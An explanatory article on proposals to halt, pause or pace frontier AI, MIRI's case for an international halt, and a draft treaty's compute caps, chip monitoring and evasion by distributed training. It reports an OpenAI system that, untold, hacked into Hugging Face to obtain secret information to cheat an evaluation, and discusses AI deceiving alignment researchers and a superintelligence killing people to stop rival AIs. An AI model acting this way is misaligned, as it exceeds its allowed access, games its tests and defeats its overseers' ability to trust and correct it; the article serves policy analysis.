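# The argument from inadequate alignment methods to a halt on AI development

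## Background: the proposals to halt, pause or slow AI

Since 2023, researchers, politicians and the heads of AI companies have proposed plans to restrain the development of the most capable AI. The plans range from banning the training of stronger systems worldwide to modestly slowing their improvement. Most start from the worry that companies are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it, and that a system that outperforms people at nearly everything might do irreversible harm. People who share this worry disagree sharply about what to do. Some of the disagreement is only verbal, because writers use words like "pause" to mean different things.

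### How developers train and align a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known developers. Such a model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out random. The developer has the network predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of such predictions, the network can write, translate and program. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each attempt at a task, such as a coding problem, and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score.

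Training a model takes calculation, or compute, which engineers count in operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for the text-prediction stage is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the compute, N the number of parameters in use and D the number of tokens. For each token, the model takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction, and working out the correction takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens would therefore need roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That requires a data centre full of specialised chips rather than an ordinary computer, which is why several proposals would control AI by limiting compute.

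Developers choose a neural network's training data and how its outputs are graded, then test the behaviour that results. They do not write that behaviour themselves, so when it goes wrong they cannot look for a faulty line of code, as a programmer can with ordinary software. The behaviour comes from the combined effect of the network's parameters, which nobody can fully interpret.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and society intend. Some methods shape the model during training. Human raters, or an AI grader applying written principles, compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Other methods check the trained model. Developers put it in situations where cheating would help it succeed, monitor its behaviour, or try to interpret its internal activity. Most of these methods are limited because they depend on somebody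 recognising bad behaviour when it occurs. A rater can reward an answer that only looks right, and a model that passes every test may act differently when its actions have real consequences.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), OpenAI said the system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had found a way to get secret information that would let it cheat on an evaluation. The damage was small, but alignment methods exist to stop this kind of failure, in which a system pursues its assigned goal by means that people did not intend and failed to prevent.

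### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Superintelligence here means AI substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The word has other uses in American politics. A Senate bill of September 2026 covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and also any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, so a system could fall under the bill without surpassing people at everything. In the same month, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies to rebrand AI as "Super Intelligence", so in that usage the phrase includes AI that already exists.

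Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It begins with AI doing part of the work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he said that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, and he attributed this mainly to AI's role in building its successors. The fear is that each generation of AI will shorten the wait for the next, leaving less time to test systems that are harder to understand. How strong this feedback loop will be is uncertain, and even the AI company employees who warn about it call the acceleration hard to predict.

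### Four proposals that people confuse

| Proposal | Who stops what | For how long | On whose authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | All developers, governments and militaries included, stop work that makes frontier AI more capable | No fixed end date | Governments, under an international agreement that they enforce |
| Pause | Frontier developers stop training models above a stated level | Until a stated date, or until a stated condition holds | The developers by agreement, or governments by a moratorium |
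| Conditional pause | A developer stops work on a model if a stated danger sign appears or a stated safeguard is missing | Until the developer has dealt with the danger | The company's own policy, an agreement among companies, or a regulator |
| Pacing | Nobody stops; developers raise capabilities more slowly | As long as safety work needs the time | Each company for its own models; governments for limits that bind all of them |

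A halt and a pause can begin with the same restrictions, but they differ in what happens by default. A six-month pause ends unless somebody extends it, whereas a halt stays in force until governments lift it. A pause with a condition for resuming falls between the two, and if the condition is demanding enough, it may last as long as a halt.

A conditional pause takes effect only if some condition is met, so it may never begin. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme for frontier developers based on evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things. The paper distinguishes this scheme from earlier calls for a moratorium, which did not depend on test results. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The best-known form of conditional pause is the responsible scaling policy, a company's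 own rules tying further development to tests and safeguards. Amodei described a much looser condition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but in that sentence he named no test for deciding this.

Pacing is the easiest of the four proposals to mistake for something stronger. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; it means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Nobody has specified how much slowing is enough. A rule that made developers wait a year before each new model would be hard to distinguish from a series of pauses, while a wait of a few weeks would change little. Pacing AI also differs from building the means to pace it later, and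 much of the confusion about the events of 2026 comes from conflating the two.

### The public calls, 2023 to 2026

The first proposal to draw worldwide attention was the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, published in March 2023. The letter called for all AI labs to begin an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditing, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI work could continue. The letter collected more than 31,000 signatures, but the labs went on training larger models.

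Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent some twenty years warning about the dangers of superhuman AI, refused to sign. He wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips used for most AI training), track every GPU sold, and set a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use for training. They would lower the ceiling over the years, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute.

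He also said that states in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. When readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, he added that he had meant conventional attacks and that he still thought the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons made sense. Of the calls described here, only his fits the definition of a halt in every respect.

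Future of Life Institute's much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. It set no date and did not name the authority that should impose the ban. It did not ask anyone to stop improving AI below the level of superintelligence, though a government enforcing the ban would have to decide at what point improving AI counts as developing superintelligence. The signatories were an unusually mixed group. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon alongside Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates.

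On 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatories passed 1,200 within a day. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several of Anthropic's founders. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

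Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the open letter as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise wrote that the signatories wanted mechanisms for future coordination, not a change of pace now. This let people with quite different views sign together. One OpenAI signatory whom Mowshowitz quotes opposes stopping AI, while another, Micah Carroll, thought that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

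In September the calls went beyond preparing for a slowdown. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), called on the frontier labs to work together on pacing. Then, on 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned in public over the danger, Amodei published a plan in three steps:

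1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
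3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as the parties can verify compliance.

Amodei describes the global step as a range of possible agreements. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

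Amodei's competitors answered within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. None of the four asked for a halt or a pause, and Berkowitz left open whether they agreed on what "slow" means.

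On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and as national legislation it could not by itself bind developers in other countries. On the same day, the campaigner Miotti urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot (2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

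At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies took a milder course, signing a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI, and repeated his view that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable.

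Yudkowsky in 2023 and Amodei in 2026 both warned that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than the work on making it safe. Yudkowsky concluded that the world should shut down large training runs, while Amodei concluded that companies should keep training but slow down. They differ first about the facts, since Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely and Yudkowsky believes that nobody can under anything like present conditions. Anyone who proposes a halt, a pause or a slower pace has to say what follows if present methods cannot prevent a catastrophe.

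## The case for an international halt

Yudkowsky's answer is that if nobody can make a superintelligence safe, governments must see to it that nobody builds one. He argued this at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation in California. The two also published an online supplement that answers objections to the book. Their argument comes apart into five premises and a conclusion:

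1. Present methods cannot make a superintelligence safe.
2. Nobody can undo a failure at that level, so developers cannot learn by trial and error.
3. Nobody can tell in advance at what level of capability the danger begins.
4. At the present pace, dangerous capability will arrive before the missing science.
5. A superintelligence built anywhere endangers people everywhere, so stopping in one place is not enough.
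6. Therefore development must stop everywhere, by international agreement.

Each premise rules out some milder policy, so a person who rejects only one of them may end up well short of a halt.

### Unsafe methods and no second try

In his TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that people could in principle make an AI care about them, but do not know how. Developers train a model until it behaves well in situations like those in its training. He and Soares think this good behavior reveals little about what the system will pursue once it is far more capable and has new options. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the supplement, compares this to the human diet. Our ancestors' tastes led them to eat healthily on the savannah, and much the same tastes now lead people to eat Oreos.

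*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI's technical governance team, describes two ways a superintelligence with the wrong goals could cause human extinction. It might kill people to stop them from building a rival AI, or they might die as a side effect of its pursuit of something else. As evidence that alignment is out of reach, the paper points to easier problems that developers have failed to solve, though it offers no full proof. For example, users can still find jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce what its developers tried to prevent.

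Several companies hope to have AI do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human scientists have made only a little progress on understanding intelligence in seventy years, so an AI that could finish the job would also be capable of deceiving them. The researchers could not tell a correct solution from a deceptive one, and if they kept asking for new proposals until they found no flaw, they might end up with a proposal whose flaw was too subtle to see. This reply holds only if checking an alignment proposal is nearly as hard as inventing one. In mathematics checking is much easier, since a computer can check a proof that took years to find, but nobody has yet stated "this AI is safe" in a form that a computer could check.

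If present alignment methods were good enough and the other premises still held, the world would need to stop careless developers from building superintelligence, but careful ones could go ahead. For example, a single international laboratory might build it while governments banned the work everywhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this plan in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* because an international team of alchemists can no more turn lead into gold than a single alchemist can. They also doubt, with less confidence, that the head of such a laboratory could keep refusing eager researchers for decades. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with their fatal test after three earlier attempts, and NASA launched Challenger after three delays. *IABIED Book Review*, a review of their book, treats the difficulty of alignment as the crux of the dispute and holds that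 if alignment is easy, people should build a superintelligence and enjoy the results.

People barely understood most technologies when they first built them, so ignorance alone is no reason to stop. Early submarines flooded and exploded, and engineers learned from the wrecks. According to the second premise, AI developers can't learn this way. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone if it prefers to. Developers have to align the system before that point, and the alignment has to hold after it, in conditions they could never safely test.

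Advocates of a halt compare testing an AI to trying out your co-worker Bob as mock dictator of your town before making him dictator of your country. You learn little from the trial, because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up. Developers could instead trick an AI into believing that it has a chance to seize power, but an AI that falls for a fake chance is a different system from one that can recognise a real one. Developers could also try to predict an AI's behaviour by reading its internal activity, but they would need a theory of how such a mind changes as it grows more capable, and they could not test that theory in advance either.

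Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers sometimes get things right on the first try, as the builders of some space probes did with strong theories and robust tools. Without a theory, even good measurements may not help. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* gives the example of the Titan, a submersible that OceanGate fitted with sensors to monitor its carbon-fibre hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull, but nobody at the company recognised an emergency. The Titan made a few more dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

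The sharp line between before and after is open to challenge. If AI systems acquire dangerous options gradually, some will probably misuse them while people can still recover, and developers would learn a lot from those failures. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the first system able to win will still differ from all the systems that could not. That is true, but how far the earlier lessons carry over depends on how much it differs, and drawing a line doesn't show that. If every failure were recoverable, ordinary regulation would be enough. Governments would license developers, make them report incidents and tighten the rules after each accident. Such rules could then handle a failure like OpenAI's system breaking into Hugging Face, because the damage was small and the developer could study what had happened.

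### Unknown thresholds and too little time

If people knew where an irreversible danger began, they could manage it by stopping at a safe distance. But Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, uses a nuclear chain reaction to explain how this could happen even though AI improves smoothly. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before. After a thousand generations, 100,000 neutrons become about four if k is 0.99 and about two billion if k is 1.01. A little more uranium is enough to raise k from 0.99 to 1.01.

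They suspect that something similar happened in human evolution. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger, yet only humans have been to the moon. AI models can grow by far more than that in a short time. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. Nobody knows which change in the brain made the difference, or therefore what to look for in an AI.

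The comparisons show that smooth growth can have abrupt results, but not that it will in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say their prediction of extinction does not depend on an abrupt change, because AI that overtook humans slowly would be just as deadly. The uncertainty about thresholds matters more for how much a halt has to cover. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* Yudkowsky and Soares write that preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely", since nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. For similar reasons, the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs even at the scale of some existing models. If the thresholds were known, governments could let development continue up to a limit well below the dangerous level. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 fits that narrower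 policy better, since it asked for a ban on superintelligence alone.

The fourth premise is about time. In 2023 Yudkowsky pointed out that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current level, and guessed that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could easily take at least half as long. That autumn most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans across the board) would arrive. MIRI (2024) reported in a strategy update that the median answer was nine years and the mean 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. If safety takes thirty years and artificial general intelligence arrives in nine, the safety work will finish about two decades too late. These are only guesses, though, because nobody can reliably forecast how long it will take to find a theory that does not yet exist.

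A halt would be unnecessary if alignment science were likely to be ready before the AI systems that need it. Governments could fund alignment research and prepare the means to shut AI projects down in case that forecast proved wrong. If the science were only slightly behind, slower development might let it catch up. Amodei's proposal to pace AI makes most sense on that assumption, so he and Yudkowsky disagree partly about whether the missing work will take months or decades.

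### Why everywhere, and why by agreement

A country that stops building AI does not protect its citizens from a superintelligence built abroad. If the danger stayed inside national borders, the bill that Sanders and Casar presented in September 2026 could protect Americans without a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, they might gain a couple of years. Yudkowsky describes the same problem among individual researchers, many of whom expect a catastrophe but keep working because they think others would carry on if they quit. An enforced agreement would change this, because each party would know that its rivals had to stop too.

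The five premises imply that nobody should build a superintelligence under present conditions. The case for a halt also requires that governments can enforce it and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues admit that the drawbacks are large. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments might abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider racing towards superintelligence more dangerous.

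Yudkowsky proposed that the halt be agreed by a coalition of countries willing to act against outsiders, because he thought a plan that required every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible. He and his colleagues at MIRI want the halt to last until people understand superintelligent systems far better and can keep them out of reckless hands. MIRI wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence.

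Someone might accept all five premises and still think no such agreement is possible. That person could only prepare for a better political moment or hope for an unlikely technical breakthrough. MIRI was in roughly this position for several years.

### How MIRI came to advocate a halt

Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. After looking into this assumption, Yudkowsky decided it was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It later spent years building a community of people concerned about existential risk. In 2013 its main work became Agent Foundations, which was theoretical research on how an idealised agent would reason and make decisions, and in 2017 it moved to a programme with more engineering. In December 2020 Soares reported that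 the 2017 effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. The title was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was serious. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarizes Yudkowsky as claiming that humanity was very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. He concluded that people should try to raise the log odds of survival, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that humanity survives. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 51% raises them by only 4%. Log odds rank plans in the same order as probability does, but they let somebody who thinks the chances are tiny count doubling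 them as a real achievement. The reply accepted the goal for the sake of argument but objected that the talk of dying sounded demotivating.

The 2022 post contained the pessimism about alignment, but MIRI did not yet put its main effort into politics. MIRI explained in its 2024 update that, until recently, it had placed much more hope in a technical solution because the obstacles to an international agreement had seemed so great. It then became less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its researchers had expected. The public also proved more willing to listen. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and at a Senate forum the majority leader asked participants for their probability of doom. MIRI therefore made it an objective to raise the chance of an international agreement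 to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and expected to prioritize policy and communications over research.

MIRI still thought that policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but chose it because every other plan seemed even less likely to succeed. Its pessimism about alignment led it to politics because alignment research might need decades, which only governments could provide. The choice depended on which of two poor chances was better, so someone as pessimistic as MIRI about alignment but more pessimistic about diplomacy could reasonably have stayed with research. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, objected in a note that MIRI printed with the update. She argued that research remained MIRI's greater strength, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and at decision makers in the laboratories would achieve more in the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation.

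If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI's fallback was an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or impose a moratorium later. By May 2025, its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, combined the two: governments would first build the off switch and then use it to halt development. The agenda called a halt "the most credible path to avoiding human extinction". In a note to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against merely keeping open the option to halt later, because they doubt that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything less than an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

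### Reaching the same conclusion without certainty of doom

Many people who want AI development to stop are much less sure than Yudkowsky that it will end in extinction. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the situation to driving through thick fog at 90 km/h, knowing that the Grand Canyon is near but not where its edge is. He read Amodei's call for pacing as a proposal to slow to about 50, and responded, "You need to stop the car!" In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Häggström then wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50. He calculated that even if six more generations of models remained before people lost control, the waits would add only 84 days.

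The image depends mainly on the driver not knowing where the edge is. The edge only has to be possibly close, and going over it much worse than stopping. But slowing down does help a driver who can see some way ahead. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 45 metres to stop from 90 km/h needs only about 14 from 50 km/h. That is enough if the driver can see 20 metres ahead, but useless if, as Häggström imagines, the driver can hardly see a hand. The dispute over pacing therefore depends partly on how early tests can reveal a dangerous capability. *Stop AI Now*, by a former student of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, takes a similar image from Bengio and admits that there may be no cliff. It still argues for stopping now, because otherwise only a very slow approach would leave time to react.

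Häggström gives the ethical argument more fully in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). In his example, a taxi driver offers to save you five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing you and your family. You would refuse even though a crash is unlikely. Häggström puts the present risk from AI in double-digit percentages, and thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. He also warns against judging each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th. The real risks are probably correlated, since most releases will be safe if alignment turns out to be easy, but a limit that allows only a small risk per model may still allow a large total risk across the industry.

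The philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the general principle in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a reason to take a small risk of extinction seriously, but it does not by itself show that a halt is the right response. Someone who is certain that the present course ends in death can accept almost any alternative, but someone who puts the risk at 10% has to ask how far a halt would reduce it and what dangers the halt would bring.

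Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk is unacceptable, noting that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They add that a halt could attract people who do not fear misalignment, because it would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and war between great powers. But those people might want a somewhat different halt. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would leave existing AI in use, which would do little for workers whose jobs today's models can already do.

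## How an international halt would work

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted is the most detailed plan for a halt so far. MIRI published it in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues call the numbers in it best guesses that negotiators would have to revise. The plan controls AI mainly through hardware, which is much harder to copy and hide than software. States would limit the compute that anyone may use for training, track chips to make sure nobody exceeds the limit, and restrict research that would make the limit useless.

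### The coalition and its limits on training

The United States and China would lead the coalition, because they are well ahead of other countries in AI. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The Council would act only by consensus, so either power could block the other. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

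The draft sets these limits on training:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must first submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The Technical Body can pause the training if the model shows worrying abilities.
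- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Nobody may train an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters would reach the 10²⁴ ceiling after about 1.7 trillion tokens. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which are 21 and 66 times the ceiling. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was comparatively inexpensive to train, took 3.3 × 10²⁴. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so the newest ones probably exceed the ceiling by more.

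The halt would bring the permitted scale of training back below that of GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. They set the limit low partly to leave a margin for better training methods.

### Registering and watching the chips

The draft measures computing capacity in units of the H100, an AI chip made by NVIDIA. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors can enter. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

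The number 16 follows from the limits on training. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, on somewhat optimistic assumptions, so 16 of them can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate they need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an unregistered cluster could do the small training runs that everyone is allowed to do, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical.

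States would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters and move them into registered facilities. That deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest of these. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s would continue for two years.

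New chips are easier to track than old ones. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines TSMC needs. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a registered facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips are doing, especially whether they are training a model or running an existing one, which is called inference. Chips exchange far more data with one another in training than in inference, so connecting them with slow cables would make large training runs impractical while still allowing inference. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the owner had described it truthfully. If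 they still could not tell what was being run, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Chips that securely report their own use would make much of this unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues think engineers need another two to five years to develop them.

To deal with suspected secret sites, the draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member with credible evidence could request one, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so as the text stands, the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own soil. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own satellites and spies, and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

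The draft also allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft, accepts that governments might refuse to open such sites and that this could make the whole scheme fail. Barnett notes, however, that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust of each other.

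### The research ban, and what people could still do

Researchers could make AI more capable without using more compute, so the draft restricts research as well. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which projects may continue under supervision and which must stop. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work.

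There is some precedent for restricting research. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person works for a private company. To monitor AI research, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They admit that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

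People could keep using the AI models that exist when the agreement takes effect. Scientists could still develop AI for particular purposes such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. The Technical Body could also exempt some projects from the ceiling, such as work on self-driving vehicles or safety testing.

Letting everyone keep using existing models is safe only if those models cannot do much to build better ones. Scher and colleagues thought this was probably true of the models of August 2025, but it is much less clear now that AI is speeding up work on its own successors. Barnett explains that a model that could do this would be hard to contain because a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train it, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Officials would therefore have to monitor even small clusters. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem,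 because nobody knows how to prove that no copy is left. The weights (the trained parameters) of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government adopting the draft today might therefore have to add rules on how people use existing AI.

### The compute cap proposed in 2023

Andrea Miotti, the campaigner who called for a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, had published a much simpler treaty three years earlier. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set the same ceiling of 10²⁴ operations but applied it to models that already existed, so members would have had to switch off GPT-4.

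| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | Above 10²⁴ operations; also any human-level AI, whatever the compute | Above 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for further training of existing models |
| Supervised training | From 10²¹ to 10²⁴, under national regulators | From 10²² to 10²⁴, under American and Chinese inspectors |
| Existing models above the ceiling | Nobody may keep or use them | People may go on using them |
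| Research on better methods | No restriction | Supervised or banned |
| Checking on members | Members declare large concentrations of chips and negotiate an inspection agency later | Registration of clusters, monitoring of chip factories, inspectors on site |
| Suspected violators | Members report them to the UN Security Council | Sanctions, then force as a last resort |

Miotti's treaty is shorter than the later draft partly because it postpones the hardest questions. It contains a promise to negotiate about enforcement, whereas much of the later draft consists of enforcement rules. Miotti's treaty is stricter about existing models. This would have prevented existing AI from being used to help build its successors, but it would also have taken away tools that many people were already using, including some that anyone could download and copy.

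### Hidden chips and scattered training

Training a forbidden model in secret at a single site would be hard. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a training run of 10²⁷ operations, spread over two years, would take about 20,000 H100s. They would draw 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes, and satellites can readily spot facilities above about 10 megawatts. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find clusters of 10,000 H100s without much trouble. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

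The obvious way to evade this is to spread the chips over many small sites. In ordinary training, the chips share their updates after every step, so developers put them close together. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their results only occasionally. Rahman, who works at MIRI, found that a determined and well-funded developer could use these methods to exceed the draft's ceiling with clusters too small to require registration.

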